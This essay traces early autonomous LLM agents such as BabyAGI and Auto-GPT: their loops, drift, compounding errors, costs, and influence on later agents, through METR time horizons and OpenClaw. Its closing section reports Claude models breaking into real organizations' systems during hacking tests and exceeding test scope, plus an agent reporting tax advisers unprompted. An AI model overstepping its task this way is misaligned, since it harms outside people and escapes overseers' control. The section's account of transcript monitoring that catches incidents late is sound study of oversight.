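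In the same run, poor memory led to repetition. On the fifth turn, the model reported an average wind speed of 3.2 meters per second over the past month. On the tenth, it did the same task again and reported 2.7. Between those turns, the waiting tasks had included one on wind speed over the past week and another on temperature over the past month. When the model rewrote the list, it swapped "week" and "month", which put the finished task back in the queue. The script did not check the new list against any record of finished work.

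Even agents that kept a record of their actions repeated themselves. One of the agents that Kinniment and colleagues built got stuck in a loop on more than half of the tasks it didn't complete. A model set to choose its words with almost no randomness, as theirs was, gives nearly the same reply to nearly the same prompt. If a command fails and the error message adds little information, the next prompt hardly differs from the last one, and the model is likely to issue the same command again.

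Long runs also filled the context window. Auto-GPT added the outcome of each command to the next prompt, and a single web page could be long. When the text no longer fit, the scaffold had to shorten it or leave something out. The simplest of the ARC Evals agents dropped its earliest actions, so it could lose track of what it had already tried. Karpathy cited the finite context window as a reason such agents went wrong. BabyAGI built each prompt afresh but still drifted, because the model kept adding tasks suggested by the last result.

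Finally, the programs had no reliable way to detect when they had finished. On the first turn of LangChain's run with the search tool, the task was to make a to-do list, but the model replied with a weather report of sun, 70 degrees, light winds and low humidity, which in effect met the run's objective. The run continued for nine more turns until it reached its cap. Auto-GPT could end a run by itself, but the same model that had done the work decided when to stop. Models also finished too early. In the WebShop test, GPT-3.5 bought something in 43 of the 50 tries, and 37 of those purchases were wrong.

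Researchers also found security flaws in Auto-GPT.

### Twenty steps at 95 percent

Even an agent that seldom makes a mistake will often fail at a long task. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that one failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. With 95% reliability and 20 steps:

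0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete a 20-step task about a third of the time and a 50-step task 8% of the time. To complete 20 steps nine times out of ten, it would need to get each step right 99.5% of the time. The 95% is only an illustration, as none of these studies measured reliability per step.

The calculation overstates failure in one respect, because agents could sometimes repair their mistakes. Kinniment and colleagues saw this especially when the error message was informative, and O'Dell's agent found a second search engine when the first didn't help. An agent that noticed and fixed half of its errors would fail at 2.5% of steps instead of 5%, and complete 20 steps about 60% of the time.

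Real steps are not independent either, and this can raise or lower the completion rate. Suppose that half of all tasks consist of steps the agent never gets wrong, and the other half of steps it gets right 90% of the time. The average is still 95%, but the agent now completes 56% of its 20-step tasks, because the failures are concentrated in the hard tasks. One error can also cause the next. In the phishing test, the main agent passed on the target's name without mentioning that the person was at Harvard, so the helper researched someone else with the same name and the email was tailored to the wrong person. Retrying also helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because an agent stuck in a loop fails for the same reason each time.

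Failed runs cost as much as successful ones. In 2023, OpenAI charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of input to GPT-4 and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. A step with 6,000 tokens in and 1,000 out therefore cost $0.18 + $0.06 = $0.24, and 50 such steps cost $12. Input made up three quarters of the cost because the scaffold had to resend the goals, instructions and history with every call. A 20-step run cost $4.80, so if 36% of runs succeeded, each success cost about $13. Someone also had to spend time finding out which runs had failed.

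New Atlas gives a similar estimate of $14.40 for 50 steps that use 8,000 tokens each. The campfire song agent cost far less, about 45 cents for 94 requests. That is under half a cent per request, enough for only about 160 tokens of GPT-4 input. Auto-GPT's standing instructions were longer than that, so most of the requests probably went to a cheaper model. O'Dell's couple of hours with Auto-GPT cost less than 20 cents, which also suggests a cheaper model. Some of the agents that disappointed people may therefore have run largely on GPT-3.5.

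### Weak model or weak scaffold?

Piltch blamed the models. He saw Auto-GPT as a chain of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and expected it to improve when they did. Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view because they changed only the model. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 doubled the score in the shop and raised the score in the household game more than sixfold.

Scaffolds made a difference too. Yang and colleagues got poor results until they added one to three worked examples to the description of each tool. When they also showed GPT-4 five suggestions from a small model trained on the shopping task, its success rate rose from 24% to 32%. *AutoGen* (2023), a paper about a rival scaffold, reports that it was hard to get Auto-GPT to follow the rules of a set of web browsing tasks, and attributes this to Auto-GPT's limited extensibility. AutoGen's developers had a product to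 promote, but Kinniment and colleagues, who did not, also thought that the quality of scaffolding and prompting had a significant effect.

The GAIA scores support both explanations. GPT-4 with plug-ins answered about three times as many questions as Auto-GPT did with GPT-4, so Auto-GPT was not making full use of its model. Part of that gap arose because the researchers picked suitable plug-ins for each question. Even with that help, GPT-4 failed more than two thirds of the easiest questions and all of the hardest.

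Later results suggest that the model limited performance more than the scaffold did. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested newer models in two scaffolds on GAIA's 165 public questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% in one scaffold and 57.6% in the other, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58.2% and 55.8%, though some settings allowed more reasoning than others. These gaps are small compared with the improvement over Auto-GPT's score of about 5% in 2023. Both scaffolds were also newer than Auto-GPT, so better models do not account for all of that improvement.

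The scaffold alone was enough to explain most failures of BabyAGI as Nakajima first published it. A much stronger model might have kept the task list in better order and reported that it could not check the weather, but it still would have had no tools and no access to its own earlier results.

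## How much did later agents owe to them?

Later agents owe BabyAGI and Auto-GPT less than the two programs' fame suggests. LangChain credits BabyAGI in writing for one type of agent, and Nakajima has kept rebuilding his own program. The other evidence is mostly that later agents resemble the two programs, which proves little because several groups were writing similar loops in the same weeks, and some had started earlier.

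### What LangChain took from BabyAGI

In April 2023, LangChain added versions of both programs to an experimental part of its library. Developers could then run either one with another company's model, a different vector database, or any of LangChain's tools.

While porting the programs, LangChain compared them with its own standard agent, which used a method called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". A ReAct agent writes a thought, picks a tool, reads the tool's output, and repeats this until it judges the task done. Each prompt contains the full record of earlier steps. Auto-GPT used much the same cycle, but its runs were too long for the full record to fit in a prompt, so it searched a vector database for the relevant parts.

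BabyAGI differed more from ReAct agents than Auto-GPT did, because it planned several steps in advance and revised the list after each step, while the other two chose only the next action. LangChain's developers had noticed that their own agents sometimes forgot the objective after a few steps, and they guessed that a written plan would help. They also credited BabyAGI with the same searchable memory as Auto-GPT, but this overstated what it could do, since its searches returned only the names of past tasks.

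On 10 May, LangChain released an agent based on this idea. Its *Plan-and-Execute Agents* (2023) describes the design as "heavily inspired by BabyAGI" and by the research paper Plan-and-Solve. A model writes the whole plan in one call, and a ReAct-style agent with tools then carries out each step. The design needs more calls, but LangChain hoped that smaller, cheaper models could handle many of them.

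LangChain's first version did not revise its plan. LangChain said it wanted to add this and noted that BabyAGI already did it. A later LangChain guide, *Plan-and-Execute*, returns to the plan after a task is finished and again credits BabyAGI. LangChain clearly took the idea from BabyAGI, though the idea's value was uncertain. In May 2023, LangChain admitted that the improvements were largely theoretical and that it had not benchmarked them.

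Other claims of influence have weaker support. VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*, a teaching page, says BabyAGI's code influenced CrewAI, a library for running teams of agents; LangGraph, LangChain's later library for building agents; and OpenAI's early Assistants examples. The page gives no sources and includes no statement from CrewAI's developers. For LangGraph, the guide confirms BabyAGI's influence on that one design. AutoGen's developers discussed Auto-GPT as a competitor, which does not show that it influenced AutoGen.

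### Would the same agents have appeared anyway?

ReAct dates from 2022, so the basic loop of thinking, acting and reading the outcome existed months before BabyAGI. Konwinski's *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (2023), a running list kept that spring, included BabyAGI and Auto-GPT alongside ReAct, LangChain's agents, OpenAI's plug-ins and Toolformer, a Meta project that trained a model to call tools. According to Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, Richards and Nakajima worked independently. If two people without a research background could publish such similar programs within days of each other, others would probably have done so soon.

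Planning ahead was not unique to BabyAGI either. On 30 March 2023, two days after Nakajima announced his prototype, researchers posted HuggingGPT, in which ChatGPT splits a request into tasks and hands each to a specialized model. Plan-and-Solve followed in May. So LangChain would probably have built its plan-and-execute agents without BabyAGI, perhaps a few weeks later.

Two projects from the same weeks went further than BabyAGI in other directions. CAMEL had two agents, each with its own personality, work together by talking as equals. Generative Agents simulated 25 characters and gave them a much better memory than BabyAGI's. The program scored each observation for importance, and its memory searches combined that score with how recent the observation was and how relevant it was to the situation. From time to time, the characters also drew general conclusions from recent events, and the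 program stored these conclusions for later use.

BabyAGI added an open-ended task list, which the model extended and reordered after every result. HuggingGPT planned once per request, and ReAct agents kept no task list. But the open-ended list was one of the main reasons BabyAGI's runs drifted and repeated themselves, so it is hard to count as a lasting technical advance.

The stronger case for BabyAGI is that it taught people how an agent works. VIPS concedes that the script "didn't solve real problems well" but calls it a "pedagogical jewel" that showed thousands of developers the pattern at a glance. It gives no source for the number, but the general point is believable, because the script was short enough to read in one sitting and its popularity gave many developers a reason to read it. Nobody has measured how much sooner agents improved as a result.

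### Nakajima's later programs

Nakajima has changed his own design so much that little of the original is left. In 2023 he published several variants with animal names, such as BabyCatAGI. He had released seven versions and a separate coding agent called Ditto by the time the online magazine Every interviewed him about babyagi-2o, his newest agent at the time.

In September 2024 Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI and gave its name to a different program, built around a database of Python functions. According to a copy of the README on ecosyste.ms, the agent first checks whether a stored function can handle the user's request. If not, it breaks the job into small reusable parts, writes a function for each, and saves them for next time. The README's example request is to get the day's score from ESPN and email it to someone. A second experimental agent starts from a description of a user,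 such as a salesperson at a software company, invents requests they might make, and writes the functions in advance. Nakajima warned that the generated code was minimal and advised against using the program in production.

The next program, babyagi-2o, was simpler. SourcePulse's *babyagi-2o* describes an agent that writes its own tools as it works, installs the software packages they need, and tries again after errors. The agent runs in a single loop, and the model ends the run by calling a function that marks the task complete. Nakajima had thus dropped the separate calls for creating and sorting tasks and added the stopping point BabyAGI lacked.

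*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) calls ActiveGraph, which appeared in May 2026, a "direct architectural successor to BabyAGI". BabyAGI overwrote its task list on every turn and kept no record of the changes. ActiveGraph instead adds each change, along with its cause, as an *event* at the end of a log that is never overwritten, and works out the current state by replaying the log from the beginning. An event can be a new goal, a reply from a model, the output of a tool, or a change to the agent's own rules.

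The current state is a graph of linked objects such as questions, documents and claims. Pieces of code called *behaviors* run when the graph changes in a particular way, rather than in an order set by a central loop. A new question, for example, triggers the behavior that researches questions. That behavior may call a model, and it adds its findings to the log, where they can trigger other behaviors.

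The log also stores every reply from a model or tool, so a developer can rebuild an old run exactly without paying for new calls. The developer can also branch off a 200-step run at step 150 to test a different setting, paying only for the remaining steps. Anyone checking the results can trace a statement back to its origin. In the paper's main example, the agent researches three sample companies, using 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and logs 671 events. The agent's claim that a robotics company's quarterly revenue rose 28% to $42 million links to its source document, the supporting evidence, and the model call that produced it.

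A log like this would have shown at once that the temperatures in BabyAGI's San Francisco forecast had no source, but it would not have stopped the model from producing them. Nakajima does not claim that ActiveGraph completes tasks more accurately than other agents. ActiveGraph could still, in principle, create work for itself forever, so it limits the number of calls, the running time and the cost.

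In his 2026 talk, Nakajima described an early use of the log for self-improvement. The agent proposes a change to one part of itself, and the program tests the changed copy on questions not used to develop the proposal. Runs of eight or thirteen rounds accepted only four or five changes. On a test of memory for long conversations, the gain was statistically significant in two of five splits of the questions, which is a modest result but more evidence than he had for the original BabyAGI.

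ActiveGraph keeps BabyAGI's goal of a program that gives itself new work, but its structure draws on older ideas. Nakajima compares it to the "blackboard" systems of the 1970s and 1980s, in which separate programs cooperated by reading from and writing to a shared data store.

### One loop and a better model

Most agents of 2025 and 2026 resemble ReAct more than BabyAGI. A single model works in a loop, calling tools, reading their output, and deciding when to stop. When METR, formerly ARC Evals, evaluates a new model, it picks a scaffold from a list that includes ReAct and two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code can keep a written to-do list, but the model updates it as it works, without separate calls for creating and sorting tasks. To-do lists are too common for this to be evidence that Claude Code descends from BabyAGI.

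The single loop became practical partly because context windows grew. Current models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens, compared with 4,097 for the first BabyAGI, so a scaffold can leave all the earlier results in the prompt. A model that has just looked up a temperature no longer loses it by the next step, though agents still run out of context on very long jobs.

Since 2023, AI companies have also trained models to use tools and to solve problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. BabyAGI had no such check, but an agent that has one can run a program, read the error and fix the fault as it works.

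*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) attributes the progress of agents to better reasoning, better tool use and greater reliability, which are mostly properties of the model. METR (2026) ran five models in two testing systems, which gives a rough check on how much the surrounding software matters. The largest gap was for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could handle tasks of 9.2 minutes in one system and 6.0 minutes in the other. Both systems were competent, and the gap between them is far smaller than the improvement in models since 2023.

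A weekend programmer can now get much further than Nakajima could. *Build an Autonomous Agent Using This Simple Recipe!*, a newsletter article, says a few lines of code are enough to build an agent that is "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable".

### From three and a half minutes to 27 hours

METR measures this improvement with the *time horizon*. It pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. It measures difficulty in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that it does not measure how long an agent can run by itself, and agents usually finish much faster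 than people.

For the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023, METR's estimate is 3.5 minutes, or 5.4 on an older set of tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers:

27 × 60 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 460

The ratio is approximate because the tasks differ, but it helps explain why people gave up on the agents of 2023. Even when METR gave GPT-4 tools and showed it the results of its actions, it failed about half the time at jobs that take a person a few minutes. Users of BabyAGI and Auto-GPT were asking for longer jobs, such as market research and whole websites.

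*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that METR's time horizons depend heavily on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of improvement was much more certain, with doubling times changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

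A more serious limitation is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. GPT-4 would presumably have done worse on real work too, so this gap does not cancel the improvement, but a 27-hour horizon is not equivalent to three days of an employee's job. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. In April 2023, people had hoped to hand over this kind of open-ended work, which has no automatic check.

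Nobody can rerun the original experiments on the same model, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its API in October 2026, as scheduled in its *Deprecation notice*.

### OpenClaw and the second craze

The closest repeat of April 2023 came in early 2026. In November 2025, Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, had published a weekend project called Clawdbot, a personal agent that people could text on WhatsApp or Telegram to manage their calendar, sort their email or run programs. It suddenly became popular in late January and was soon renamed OpenClaw. According to a commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly, it gained 25,000 GitHub stars in one day. Auto-GPT had taken about four weeks to reach 33,000.

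Much of what followed resembled what had happened with Auto-GPT. Users ran up unexpected bills. They also found a spectacle to share in Moltbook, a social network where agents posted manifestos and stories about their lives. Some press reports treated it as a sign of approaching superintelligence. *Agents Unleashed*, a newsletter article, played down the posts, comparing them to the text that language models had been producing since GPT-3.

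The main difference was that OpenClaw could do useful work. O'Reilly's commentator connected it to his accounts and had it write code, submit changes and run his daily team meetings. He mainly credits better models, which could use several tools in sequence and recover from errors, and notes that none of the program's parts was new. OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files that both the user and the agent can read and edit, and it uses no vector database. One file specifies which applications the agent should connect to and when, so it can start work without a new request. Neither article traces any of this to BabyAGI's code.

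Because OpenClaw worked, people trusted it with their passwords, email and files, so its security flaws mattered more than those of earlier agents. Researchers found 135,000 copies exposed on the internet, and attackers could have run code on the owner's machine through more than 15,000 of them. They also found over 800 malicious add-ons in its public directory, some of which stole passwords. Auto-GPT's README had warned of malicious plug-ins in 2023, when agents had access to much less that was worth stealing.

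### Break-ins during tests

In 2023, agents were often not capable enough to do harm. Neidle's agent tried to report tax advisers without being told to, but failed. By 2026, agents that overstepped their instructions could succeed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' computer systems without permission during tests of hacking ability. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had put them on the real internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, allowed internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of that test in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organizations.

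The models ran without the safeguards against hacking in Anthropic's general releases, so these cases do not show how often ordinary users' agents break into systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the cases to the company's own operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

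ChaosGPT made people worry about users who give agents evil goals. The testers in 2026 gave their agents ordinary exercises, such as retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The harm came from how the agents carried out these exercises, which is closer to Etzioni's worry in 2023 that agents would be hard to control.

The incidents also bear on Herd's hope that people could supervise agents by reading their plain-English reasoning. Anthropic found the four break-ins by searching written records of its models' work, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious. But it found the break-ins only after they had happened, and it discovered one from January 2026 more than half a year later because its first search had missed that set of transcripts.
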